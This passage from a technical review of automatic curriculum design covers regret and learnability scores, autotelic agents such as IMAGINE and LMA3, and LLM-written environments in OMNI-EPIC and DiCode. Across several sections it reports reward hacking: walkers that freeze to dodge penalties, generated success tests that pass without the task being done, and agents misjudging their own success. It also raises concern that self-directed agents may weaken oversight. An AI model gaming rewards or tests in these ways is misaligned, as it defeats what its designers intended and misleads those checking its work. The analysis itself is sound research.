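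The regret estimates fail here too. After one lucky attempt, R_max is 1, so MaxMC stays at about 0.5 even if the value estimates are perfect. PAIRED has a similar weakness because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average.

Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, which rules out the coin toss. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), Monette, Letcher and colleagues extend the score to tasks with many possible returns by using the variance of the return, but they also assume a deterministic environment. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) makes the same assumption and leaves random environments to future work.

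The problem can arise even in a deterministic environment if the learner cannot see enough of it. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, an agent that guesses has a solve rate of 0.5 in each maze.

Grader errors can also introduce chance, which matters for language models whose proposers are rewarded based on solve rates. If the true solve rate is p and the grader gives the wrong verdict with probability d, on good and bad answers alike, the measured solve rate is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d. When d is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every task, so every task appears perfectly learnable. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a common training algorithm for language models and finds that the speed of learning falls to zero as d approaches 0.5. A proposer rewarded for intermediate solve rates may therefore come to favour tasks that the grader marks unreliably.

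One remedy is to measure change in the solve rate instead of its level. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), which trains an agent in Minecraft, keeps a fast and a slow running average of the solve rate on each task. Their difference is large when the agent is improving and near zero when its solve rate is flat, as with the coin toss. For language models, *Beyond Solvability* (2026) multiplies a task's room for improvement by the rise in its reward during training, so a task with a flat or falling reward scores zero. Both approaches need measurements over time, so they cannot score a new task after a single round. They may also overlook a hard task on which the agent has not started to improve.

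*OMNI* (2023) corrects for luck by subtracting the success rate of an agent that acts at random, which would reduce the score of a plain coin toss to zero. The correction would not help if the two doors came at the end of a long maze, because a random agent would rarely reach them.

None of these corrections measures whether the designer wants the robot to learn a task. In JaxNav, the levels that SFL selected had many corners and tight gaps, and their routes were only slightly longer than those in the other methods' levels. That is useful practice for a robot in a cluttered warehouse, but a designer who needed long-distance navigation would need another way to train it. A level that the robot solves half the time through a loophole in the reward would score as highly as one it solves half the time as intended. Yang and colleagues add that p(1 − p) does not measure novelty or variety of meaning.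 According to Rutherford and colleagues, a later method by Tzannetos and colleagues also favours tasks related to a set of target tasks, but the designer must supply the targets.

### TRACED: adding prediction errors

Later work has tried to improve the regret estimates themselves. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, start from ACCEL and change how it ranks levels. They train a second model to predict the next state of the environment and add its average error to PVL:

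estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error

where α sets the weight of the new term. They argue that PVL captures only errors in the value estimates and omits errors caused by misunderstanding how the environment behaves. They also add a bonus, called Co-Learnability, for levels whose practice is followed by a drop in the estimated regret of the levels replayed next. It is a rough measure, because all the levels in one training step receive the same credit.

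After 10,000 updates, TRACED's agents solved an average of 66% of trials on twelve unfamiliar mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for Prioritised Level Replay. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and replay 65%. TRACED therefore learned faster, but replay nearly matched it with twice the training. Cho and colleagues do not report TRACED's results at 20,000 updates because performance had oscillated in longer trial runs. On a simulated two-legged walker, TRACED solved 36% of trials, compared with 29% for ACCEL after the same number of updates. On mazes of 100 × 100 tiles, it solved 10%, slightly below the 12% for replay after twice the training.

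Most of the gain came from the prediction error. In a separate comparison on the mazes, ACCEL alone averaged 49%, ACCEL with the prediction error 65%, and the full method 70%. Adding only Co-Learnability to ACCEL lowered the average to 40%.

Cho and colleagues compared TRACED with SFL only in JaxNav with several robots, using three training runs per method and about a fifth of the original number of updates. The two methods did about equally well, so these results don't show that TRACED improves on SFL's learnability estimate, p(1 − p). The coin-toss objection also still applies to TRACED. If a random event changes what happens next, no model can predict it, so the prediction error stays high even after the learner has nothing more to gain.

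### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that PVL looks for the wrong kind of surprise. It rises when the learner does better than predicted, whereas a hard level should make it do worse. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures how far an attempt fell below its most promising point. Leaving out discounting, the estimate for a stretch of n steps is

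G = max over j from 0 to n of [r_0 + … + r_{j−1} + V(s_j)] − [r_0 + … + r_{n−1} + V(s_n)]

where r_k is the reward at step k and s_j is the state after j steps. The full score averages this over different starting points and lengths.

For example, suppose the learner starts with a predicted value of 0.5, sees the goal and predicts 0.9, then takes a wrong turn and runs out of time, for a reward of 0. Over the whole attempt, G is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. On level A in the earlier example, the prediction stays at 0.4 and the attempt ends with a reward of 1. That reward is the highest value in the attempt, so G is 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be for a level the learner has mastered.

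An overoptimistic value function could still give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the learner has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels until the learner first solves them. The derivation assumes a deterministic environment, so the coin toss still causes an error. If the learner correctly predicts 0.5 and then loses, G is 0.5, although no policy could have done better.

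The second change, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), brings back a network that designs levels, as in PAIRED. The network fills in maze tiles as they come into the learner's view, instead of building the whole maze in advance. It can then receive a reward at each step for the part it has just built, which makes it easier for the network to learn which placements were useful.

Mead and colleagues tested both changes in ordinary mazes and in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes with a locked door, the door does not block the learner's route, so the learner can ignore the key, but the test mazes always required it. The researchers also tried Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives average solve rates on unfamiliar levels, with dashes where they report no result.

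| Method | Mazes | Key mazes, 13 × 13 | Key mazes, 21 × 21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | – | 2% |
| Replay with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | 36% |
| Replay with MNA | 92% | 84% | 43% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | – | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 31% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 80% | 49% |

The new score made the largest difference in the small key mazes, where replay with MaxMC did worse than random levels. DEGen added little there. It performed about as well as replay at 17 × 17 tiles (78% compared with 77%) and was clearly better only at 21 × 21. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL. DEGen also needs an environment where the designers can work out which parts of a level the learner is about to see, which Mead and colleagues expect to be harder in 3D games and real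 robotics.

Some of the rankings reversed in Sokoban. ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA, and SFL almost failed. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. SFL can only choose among randomly generated levels, so it probably found few that the learner could sometimes solve. Mead and colleagues used their maze settings for every method without retuning them, which may have hurt some methods more than others. Still, a designer who chose a score from the maze results alone would have made a poor choice for Sokoban.

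## IMAGINE and LMA3: agents that put their own goals into words

PAIRED and the methods that followed it vary the maze or map, but the designers choose the goal. Autotelic agents choose their own goals, so they need a way to generate them, each with a description and a measure of progress. Colas and colleagues note in their survey of such agents that the measure defines what it means to achieve a goal. For example, two agents might both adopt the goal "tidy the table", but they will learn different skills if one counts an empty table as success and the other counts plates in straight rows.

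Many earlier autotelic agents represented a goal as a state to reach, such as a target image. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a goal can include things the agent has no control over, such as the colour of the sky. A goal put into words, such as "go to the garden", can leave those things out. An agent can also easily recombine words to form new goals, such as "pick up the carrot" from "pick up the apple", but this produces many goals that no agent could achieve.

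### IMAGINE and its social partner

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built IMAGINE, an agent that learns what its goals mean from descriptions of its own behaviour. The agent controls a hand in Playground, a flat simulated world where each scene contains three objects from 32 types, including dogs, cacti, sofas and water. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make living things grow by bringing them supplies. Animals grow with food or water, but plants grow only with water. The agent starts without goals or language and never receives an external reward.

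IMAGINE's agent has a social partner, a hand-coded program that acts as a parent. At the start of an episode, the agent announces its goal, and the partner puts the necessary objects in the scene. At the end, the partner lists what the agent achieved, in sentences such as "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and adds the rest to its stock of goals. The designers decide which outcomes the partner mentions, but they don't assign the agent's goals. The Playground environment has 256 achievable goals, and the partner never mentions 64 of them, which the researchers keep for testing.

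The agent uses the descriptions to train two networks together. A language encoder turns each sentence into a list of 100 numbers. A reward function takes those numbers and the final scene, and outputs 1 if the agent achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. The sentences the partner used for a scene are positive examples, and all other sentences the agent knows are negative examples. The policy then learns to earn this reward through reinforcement learning. The agent also rechecks old attempts against other goals, so a failed attempt to grasp a cat can still teach it how to grasp a dog.

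IMAGINE forms new goals by swapping words. It treats two words as equivalent if two known sentences differ only in those words. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" equivalent.

### An imagined goal, from sentence to reward

Suppose the agent also knows "grasp green tree". Swapping the verb gives "grow green tree", which the partner never mentions. An episode with this goal goes as follows:

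1. The agent picks the sentence and announces it. Once imagination is switched on, half of its goals are imagined ones.
2. The partner puts a green tree, some water and one random object in the scene.
3. The encoder turns the sentence into numbers, and the policy moves the hand. The agent has only learned to grow animals, so at first it is as likely to bring a plant food as water.
4. The reward function compares the final scene with the first one. It has learned from animals that "grow" goes with an increase in size, so it outputs 1 if the tree is larger.
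5. Training makes the successful actions more likely, and over many episodes the agent brings water to plants more often.

Nobody told the agent that trees can grow or what they need. The reward function generalized "grow" from animals to plants, and the agent learned how to grow them by trial and error.

Swapping words also produces the goal "grow red lamp". The agent may carry water to the lamp, but lamps never grow, so an accurate reward function will always output 0. "Grasp red blue thing" has no clear meaning, since each object has a single colour, but the reward function still outputs 0 or 1, and the policy trains on that output. Colas and colleagues suggest training several reward functions and discarding goals for which their outputs differ, but did not test this.

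When the agent knows all the sentences the partner uses, it can form 136 new ones by swapping words. Of these, 56 are among the 64 test goals, and the other 80 are impossible or meaningless.

### What imagining goals added

Averaged over ten training runs, agents that imagined goals achieved 76% of the test goals, compared with 51% for agents that practised only the goals the partner had described. Imagining goals also led agents to explore more. They interacted with objects more often in ways the partner had never described, such as taking water to furniture.

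The impossible goals seem to have hurt performance little, since an agent that imagined only achievable goals did about as well on the test as one that used plain word-swapping. But when Colas and colleagues added random strings of words, doubling the number of useless goals, the advantage over agents without imagination was no longer significant.

The gain from imagination also depended on the policy's architecture. IMAGINE's policy processes each object separately with the same network, which makes it easier to transfer a skill from one object to another. Agents whose policy processed the whole scene at once achieved 15% of the test goals with imagination and 17% without it.

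The reward function was much less reliable on new sentences, which are the kind of goal that the agent invents for itself. In a separate test on recorded attempts, its F1 score was 0.98 for sentences it had trained on and 0.64 for the test goals. F1 combines false alarms and missed successes, and a perfect score is 1.

### LMA3: a language model as the partner

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, replaced the hand-coded partner with ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. Their agent, LMA3, plays a text game set in a kitchen and takes 25 actions per episode. The language model has three jobs:

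- As relabeller, it reads the record of an episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
- As goal generator, it combines two to four goals that the agent has already reached into a more complex one. For example, it proposed serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair.
- As reward function, it reads the record and decides which goals the agent achieved. It also checks the relabeller's list.

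The learning method is deliberately simple. The kitchen is the same in every episode, so the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that earned credit for each goal and repeats it when the goal comes up again.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. To find out whether these included skills that people would want, the researchers wrote 69 goals of their own, such as slicing a potato or opening the fridge, and did not show them to the agent. After training, they searched the agent's stored sequences with an accurate checker and found a working sequence for 98% of these goals. The relabeller had sometimes missed a goal that the agent achieved.

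Colas and colleagues write that LMA3 needs no human input, but they influenced its goals through the prompts. The researchers asked the relabeller for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals". When they replaced 11 plain examples in the prompt with more abstract ones, such as "use the oven for the second time", the agent's goals became more varied. The goal generator's complex goals were all recipes of some kind, which the researchers attribute to the narrow setting.

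To measure errors in the rewards, people labelled 100 attempts. The language model gave credit for 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. The sample is small, but even these error rates can matter a lot for hard goals, where most attempts fail. If the agent succeeded in 50 of 1,000 attempts at a goal, the model would give credit for about 46 of the successes and 86 of the 950 failures, so nearly two-thirds of the credited attempts would be failures. Because LMA3 keeps only the shortest credited sequence, a short failure could also replace a longer sequence that works.

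The reward function's check on the relabeller is not fully independent either, because the same language model does both jobs. One of the designers' examples for the relabeller also contains a small mistake. It puts the cutting of a potato at step 84, but the cut happens at step 85, so a sequence that ended at step 84 would stop just before the cut.

### Can descriptions pass on human values?

In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) propose agents that choose their own goals but that people can teach, much as parents teach children. They argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous, while one that needed instructions at every step would hardly be intelligent. IMAGINE is one of their early examples, because the partner guides the agent's goals by describing only some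 interactions.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to culture in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*. Imagined goals reuse the partner's words and categories, so they also reflect what the partner finds worth noticing. On this view, agents that develop among people and their language would learn human norms, values and interests. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) write that language conveys "our morals and values" and can help align autotelic agents with human preferences.

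IMAGINE's results support part of this. The agent could not imagine any goal containing the word "flower", which the partner never used. But it could imagine all of the other 56 test goals, even though the partner never mentioned those either. For example, it tried to grow plants without ever being told about growing them. To prevent the agent from imagining a goal, the partner would have to avoid every set of sentences from which the agent could assemble it.

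The agent also treats a description as a goal whether or not the outcome is good. If IMAGINE's partner said "you broke the vase", IMAGINE would adopt breaking the vase as a goal. LMA3 learned "waste food" as a goal, although the phrase expresses disapproval in ordinary English. Sigaud and colleagues list learning whether subtle feedback is positive or negative among the questions that remain largely unaddressed.

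Even if the partner describes only good outcomes, the learned reward function determines what the sentences mean in practice. "Grow" came to mean that an object got larger, which happened to work for plants. With a goal such as "help the cook", the partner's examples might fit several rules, such as handing over an ingredient or just standing near the cook, and the agent could learn the wrong one. IMAGINE's reward function already had trouble with new combinations of colours, objects and three verbs. These experiments show that language can pass on vocabulary and interests, but they don't yet show that it can pass on values, because neither Playground nor the kitchen tested moral choices.

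Replacing the partner with a language model adds a further risk. Colas and colleagues warn that language models convey false information and harmful biases, which could make agents that rely on them behave harmfully. They want agents to revise what they learn from language models based on their own experience. This makes sense for facts, since an agent can discover by experiment that lamps don't grow. It is less clear what experiment would correct a bad value, and an agent that can revise the values it was taught may also be harder to steer.

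### How much should the partner say?

Teodorescu and colleagues tested different kinds of feedback in ScienceWorld, a text game with simple physics. They kept the agent in the kitchen and focused on freezing and boiling water. A goal is a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when that exact phrase appears in the game's description of the room, so the reward involves no judgement. The researchers chose 14 goals for the partner to treat as important, some of which required getting water first. They compared partners that said different amounts after each episode.

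| What the partner describes | Average score on the 14 goals |
|---|---|
| Only the 14 goals, when achieved | 71.9 |
| Nothing | 4.2 |
| Everything the agent achieved | 0.0 |

With no descriptions, the agent learned only when it happened to achieve the goal it was pursuing. With exhaustive descriptions, it collected about 50,000 goals, many of them trivial, such as one container being inside another. It almost never practised the 14 that mattered, and the researchers stopped these runs halfway.

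In both IMAGINE and LMA3, people had to narrow down what was worth describing. Although IMAGINE's partner gave every valid description, and the agent did worse with fewer, the partner could choose from only 192 sentences that the designers had already picked.

Bad goals did much less damage than bad feedback. In another version, the agent received goals chosen at random from a list of the 14 goals plus 100 nonsense ones, each naming a made-up substance. It scored 67.7, not significantly different from 71.9. Pursuing nonsense goals still led the agent to try various things, and the partner pointed out any useful results.

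This differs from IMAGINE, where random strings of words cancelled the benefit of imagination. One possible reason is that an exact text match never gives credit for a made-up substance, but a learned reward function might. The tests also differed, since IMAGINE used test goals that the partner had never described.

The highest score, 87.3, came from an agent that favoured goals it achieved about half the time and kept exploring after each attempt. That preference is close to the idea behind the learnability score p(1 − p), but the agent applied it to goals that a partner had already selected.

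### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems often use a language model as the agent itself. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), the agent predicts how much it is improving on each of many goals and uses the predictions to choose between them. *HERAKLES* (2025) has a language model select skills for a lower-level policy to carry out. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) extends a standard language-model agent so it can write its own tasks.

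Designers can influence such agents through the prompt. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents that share a simulated world, compares three versions of the prompt. One gives no motivation, and another encourages invention. The default states that agents have "no set goal" but also suggests things they might do, including exploring, cooperating, competing and fighting.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours with no task or reward, but gave each agent a file that described it as curious and easily bored. The 13 agents climbed hills, built towers, drew pictures with blocks and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Their networks did not change during the runs, but the agents learned by writing notes, which they kept when the researchers reset the session every hour.

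These agents also judge their own success, with mixed results. One claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked the timings and found them too short for real catches. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Another wrote in its notes, incorrectly, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased every mention of this claim.

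Designers can read and edit written notes, which gives them a form of control that IMAGINE's reward network lacks. When Cloos and colleagues erased one agent's notes on how to make extra blocks, the number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks stayed the same. They still caution that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions and may weaken human oversight. They recommend extra monitoring and containment for agents with this much freedom, and they ran their own agents in an isolated simulation that recorded everything the agents did.

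## OMNI-EPIC: a language model that writes environments and reward code

OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write both the environment and the goal. Each task is a Python program that builds a simulated world, rewards a robot and tests whether the robot succeeded. By contrast, LMA3 could put almost any goal into words but always pursued those goals in the same kitchen, and PAIRED's adversary could rearrange the maze but not change the goal.

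The range of environments a proposer can create depends on its encoding, the format in which it describes them. An encoding can be a list of numbers, a small neural network or a program. A more expressive encoding allows more kinds of task but gives designers fewer guarantees about what the system will propose.

### From terrain parameters to programs

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. POET starts with flat ground, makes small random changes to courses that its walkers can handle, and trains a separate walker on each course. It also regularly tests whether a walker from one course would do better on another course than that course's own walker.

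A POET course is a short list of numbers for the stump heights, gap widths, step heights, number of steps and roughness of the ground. The designers chose these features and capped each one. For example, gaps can be at most 10 units wide and staircases can have at most nine steps. The designers also wrote a single reward function for all courses. It rewards moving forward, subtracts a little for tilting and motor effort, and gives −100 for a fall. POET accepts a new course only if the walker from the parent course scores between 50 and 300 on it. A score of 230 at the end of the course counts as solving it.

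The designers therefore know the widest possible gap and exactly what will earn reward before a run starts, but this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. When the researchers trained new walkers directly on three of POET's hard courses, the walkers learned to freeze in front of obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Their best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the ground's height there. Random changes can add nodes and connections to the network, so in theory it can generate any landscape at any level of detail. The designers still fix the reward, and every task is still to walk from left to right. But no parameter sets the widest gap, so to cap it they would have to measure each landscape after the network generates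 it.

The new encoding also required a new way to measure novelty. The original POET favoured courses whose parameters differed from those of earlier ones. Enhanced POET compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it may rank first among high stumps. A course counts as novel if the walkers rank in an unusual order on it, even if nobody can name the feature responsible. On the original courses, this measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to produce the same variety and difficulty.

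Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the novel courses each system created and eventually solved. The original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET was still adding courses at 60,000. They attribute the plateau to the original's limited encoding, which gradually stopped yielding new courses. They also accept that nobody can predict what a run of such a system will find.

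Program code removes most of the remaining limits. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation given enough time and memory, so a Python program can in principle define any environment that a computer can simulate, from a logic puzzle to a football match. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine even whether an arbitrary program will finish. Designers can read, run and test a generated environment, but they have no equivalent of a cap on gap width to rule out unwanted tasks beforehand. They also lose the fixed reward, since OMNI-EPIC writes a new one for every task.

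### One cycle of OMNI-EPIC

1. **Archive.** The system stores the description and code of every task that the robot has learned or failed to learn. The archive begins with three descriptions from the researchers: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal.
2. **Task generator.** The system picks a task at random and retrieves up to five learned and five failed tasks that resemble it. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, reads these and describes a new task in English.
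3. **Environment generator.** The same model turns the description into Python code, with five example programs as a guide. If the code produces an error, the model reads the error message and tries to repair it. After five failed attempts, the system drops the task.
4. **Second check.** Another model, GPT-4o, compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting.
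5. **Training.** A simulated R2D2 robot practises for two million time steps. It can move forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. It starts with the policy from the most similar task it has learned, and each task ends up with its own policy.
6. **Success test.** A function in the generated program decides whether the robot succeeded. If it failed, a language model can revise the environment, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. Tasks that the robot still can't learn go into the archive as failures.

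### Inside the code for a moving bridge

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge whose segments move up and down. OMNI-EPIC then proposed a harder version with one-metre gaps between the segments. The centres of the two end platforms are 25 metres apart, and the six segments between them rise and fall by a metre every two seconds. The generated program contains five main functions:

- The reset function puts the robot on the start platform and sets the clock to zero.
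- The step function records the robot's distance from the end platform, carries out its action and moves each segment to its next height.
- The reward function adds two amounts. One is +1 if the robot's body is above the level of the platform surface, and −1 if it isn't. The other is the distance gained towards the end platform, divided by the length of the time step.
- The termination function ends the episode if the robot's body drops below the middle of the start platform.
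- The success function checks whether the robot is within 0.25 metres of the centre of the end platform.

The progress reward does encourage crossing. A robot can't collect it repeatedly by walking back and forth, because each step back loses as much reward as a step forward gains. But a robot that never leaves the start platform also receives the +1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a time step lasts 0.1 seconds and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Standing still earns 1,000. Crossing in 200 steps and then standing on the far side earns 1,000 plus 25/0.1 = 250 for progress, a total of 1,250. Falling halfway, after 100 steps, earns about 225. Trying to cross therefore has a higher expected reward than standing still only if the robot succeeds more than about 76% of the time. Discounting later rewards at the rate that Faldor and colleagues used lowers this threshold to about 40%. A robot just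 beginning to learn would probably succeed less often than that.

The robot did learn to cross this bridge, perhaps because it started from a policy that could already cross a similar one. Still, the incentive is much like the one that made POET's walkers freeze. Here it came from the designers, whose example programs and seed tasks also reward the robot for every step it survives. The incentive is stronger in another generated task, where the robot must lower a drawbridge and cross it. The episode ends when the robot arrives, so finishing early forfeits the remaining +1s.

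### When the success test is wrong

The published programs also contain mismatches between the English description of success and the code that tests for it.

| Task | Success in the description | Success in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge with gaps | The robot reaches the end platform | The robot is within 0.25 m of the platform's centre |
| Cube in an arena | The robot pushes a cube into a target zone | The robot itself is in the zone |
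| Box and wall | The robot climbs on a box and jumps on top of a wall | The robot touches any part of the wall |
| Building site | All debris is in the correct bins and the robot is back at the start | Each piece has touched the robot and then its bin, and the robot is back |

The bridge test is too strict. The 0.25 metres is half the platform's thickness, whereas half its width would be 1.5 metres, so the program probably uses the wrong dimension. The other three tests are too lenient. In the building-site task, for example, the bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them.

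The cube task shows how the reward and the success test can share an error. The "push" reward and the test both use a function that measures distance from the robot, but they need the distance from the cube to the zone. The robot can therefore earn the reward and pass the test by walking into the zone without touching the cube. A nearly identical task in the same run measured the correct distance.

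Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is less vulnerable to reward hacking than the reward function, because the robot doesn't train on the test. This helps when the reward has a loophole and the test doesn't. But the language model writes both in the same program, so one misunderstanding can affect both. If the cube task is wrongly archived as learned, the task generator may later build on a skill the robot doesn't have, and the faulty code may serve as an example for new programs.

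To check the success test, Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed the described task. Their judgements matched the test's results 72.7% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be due to human mistakes, and the figure doesn't separate false successes from false failures, but disagreement in more than a quarter of cases is a lot for a test used to decide which tasks count as learned. The researchers also tried having a vision-language model judge success from snapshots of the robot, but found it not yet accurate enough.

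### Experiments and ablations

The researchers first ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without training a robot and counted every task as learned. Starting from the three seeds, it generated tasks such as dodgeball, clearing restaurant tables and searching a building for a person. Over three repeats, its tasks were significantly more varied than those from versions without either the archive or the two checks for interest.

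The researchers then ran the system five times with real training. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the second check rejected one. The system used the failures to adjust later tasks. For example, after the robot failed to cross an obstacle course, OMNI-EPIC proposed one with fewer obstacles. The next table compares that run with runs in which they changed the task generator's input.

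| Task generator's input | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Examples chosen at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| No mention of learnability in the prompt | 0 |

These are single runs, so the exact numbers mean little, but the large differences suggest that what the designers put in the prompt strongly affects whether the tasks suit the robot. Robots also learned more when they reused earlier policies. Over five repeats of 25 tasks each, they learned a median of 63.2% of tasks when starting from an earlier policy, compared with 36.8% when starting from scratch.

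### Interestingness as a guide to what people want

An enormous space of programs contains countless tasks that a robot could learn but nobody would care about, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Filtering tasks by solve rate can't exclude these. Researchers have tried formulas for novelty and diversity, but as *OMNI* explains, systems that optimise such formulas tend to find trivial ways to score highly. For example, an agent might produce endless superficial variations.

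OMNI instead asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting. People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their text should have learned something about these judgements. In a simplified version of the game Crafter, the researchers took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as "collect N wood" with N from 2 to 10, and 1,023 extremely challenging ones. The system gave GPT-3 a list of what the agent could already do, and GPT-3 predicted which tasks were interesting. The system then multiplied the chance of choosing a task predicted to be boring by 0.001. Agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or only by how fast they were improving.

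This is evidence that a language model can recognise numerical repeats as boring. It is weaker evidence that the model's judgement would generally match a designer's, because the researchers decided in advance which tasks were interesting and made most of the boring ones by a simple rule. OMNI-EPIC's main measure of progress has a related weakness. It counts new tasks that the robot learns and a language model rates as interesting, so it partly tests the system by its own standard.

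Selecting tasks by interestingness spares the designer from listing the useful ones. But interestingness reflects what many people have written rather than what one designer needs. A warehouse operator, for example, might want a robot to practise the same dull movement thousands of times. OMNI-EPIC's second check also accepts a task for any one of several reasons, including being novel, surprising, useful to humans or fun to watch, so a task that is only fun to watch can pass. The designer could rewrite the prompt to require usefulness in a warehouse, so that the model has to judge something more specific than general human interest.

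One advantage of OMNI-EPIC is that neither language model changes during a run. PAIRED trains its adversary to raise a score, which rewards it for exploiting any error in the score. OMNI-EPIC doesn't train its task generator to pass the check, so the generator isn't rewarded for exploiting the check's errors, although the check can still be wrong.

### The bounds that remain

Faldor and colleagues limit the code to PyBullet, an existing physics simulator, so every task takes place in a world that PyBullet can simulate. The robot, R2D2, is another firm limit. For example, it can't do a task that requires hands, whatever the reward function rewards.

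The seed tasks constrain the system less, since the five training runs began with the same three seeds but led to very different tasks. The example programs may have a more lasting influence, because the survival reward keeps recurring.

A prompt limits the tasks a system proposes only if the language model follows it. The task generator's prompt requires designs that pose "no harm to humans" and align with human values and ethics. It also forbids tasks that involve picking up, carrying or stacking objects, because the robot can't do these things. Yet during the long run without training, the system proposed picking up debris, carrying a heavy ball and stacking dishes. The building-site program counted a piece of debris as "picked up" when the robot touched it. The ban on harmful designs is also only an instruction in the prompt, and no separate program enforces it.

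Faldor and colleagues hope to eventually let the system install or modify any simulator, or write a new one. That would remove one of the firmest limits on the tasks it can create, and designers would probably need to isolate the generated code from other computers.

### Dreaming in Code: generated worlds with a fixed reward

DiCode, the system in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, also has a language model write environment code, but its designers keep control of the reward and the success test. They want an agent to master one game, Craftax, in which players gather resources, make tools and fight their way down through a series of floors. The generated code can set the starting situation, change rules such as how much damage an enemy does, and choose a goal. The goal must combine achievements that the game engine already recognises, such as making an iron sword,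 so the language model never has to write its own test for them.

The reward is the game's normal reward plus a bonus for completing the level's goal. Without the bonus, agents collected easy rewards, such as those for eating and gathering, and ignored the goal. As a result, the language model could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent wasn't attempting. The bonus is therefore at least twice the agent's recent average return in the normal game. The agent gets no reward for achievements that the level gives it at the start.

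DiCode also runs 20% of its training steps in the normal game. These steps come directly from C, the tasks the designers care about. They help correct for generated levels with unrealistic rules, such as unusually weak enemies.

In unfamiliar Craftax worlds, agents trained with DiCode had an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15%. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained with other methods never did. When the language model could choose goals but not reshape the levels, the return fell to 42.82. When it had neither information about the agent's progress nor an earlier level to build on, the return fell to 41.12, so generating code did not help by itself.

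The tradeoff is a narrower range of tasks. DiCode can rearrange Craftax and change some of its rules, but it can't invent new physics. Designers also have to write a new interface for each game or simulator.

### SIMA 2 and Genie 3: worlds without readable rules

An environment can be a neural network instead of a program that people can read. *SIMA 2* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that follows instructions in 3D virtual worlds. Some of these worlds come from Genie 3, a learned world model that generates what the agent sees next in response to its actions. The agent could act in these photorealistic worlds and improved there using only experience it had generated itself.

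The error in OMNI-EPIC's cube task is visible in a few lines of Python, and a designer could fix it by measuring the distance from the cube. A Genie 3 world has no readable code that defines its rules and no variable that stores the cube's position, so a success detector would have to judge from the images whether the cube was in the zone. This may be hard for longer tasks. According to the report, SIMA 2 still has difficulty with complex tasks that need many steps of reasoning and goal verification.

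## PAE and SEAgent: practice tasks on live websites and desktop software

PAE, a system by Zhou and colleagues, practises on live websites such as Amazon and GitHub. SEAgent practises in desktop programs such as GIMP, an image editor. Their tasks are closer to what users will ask for than those in PAIRED's mazes, LMA3's kitchen or OMNI-EPIC's simulated worlds. But those simulators start afresh with every episode, so nothing an agent does there affects anyone outside the training run. Real software is harder to reset and keep constant, and tasks on it are harder to grade.

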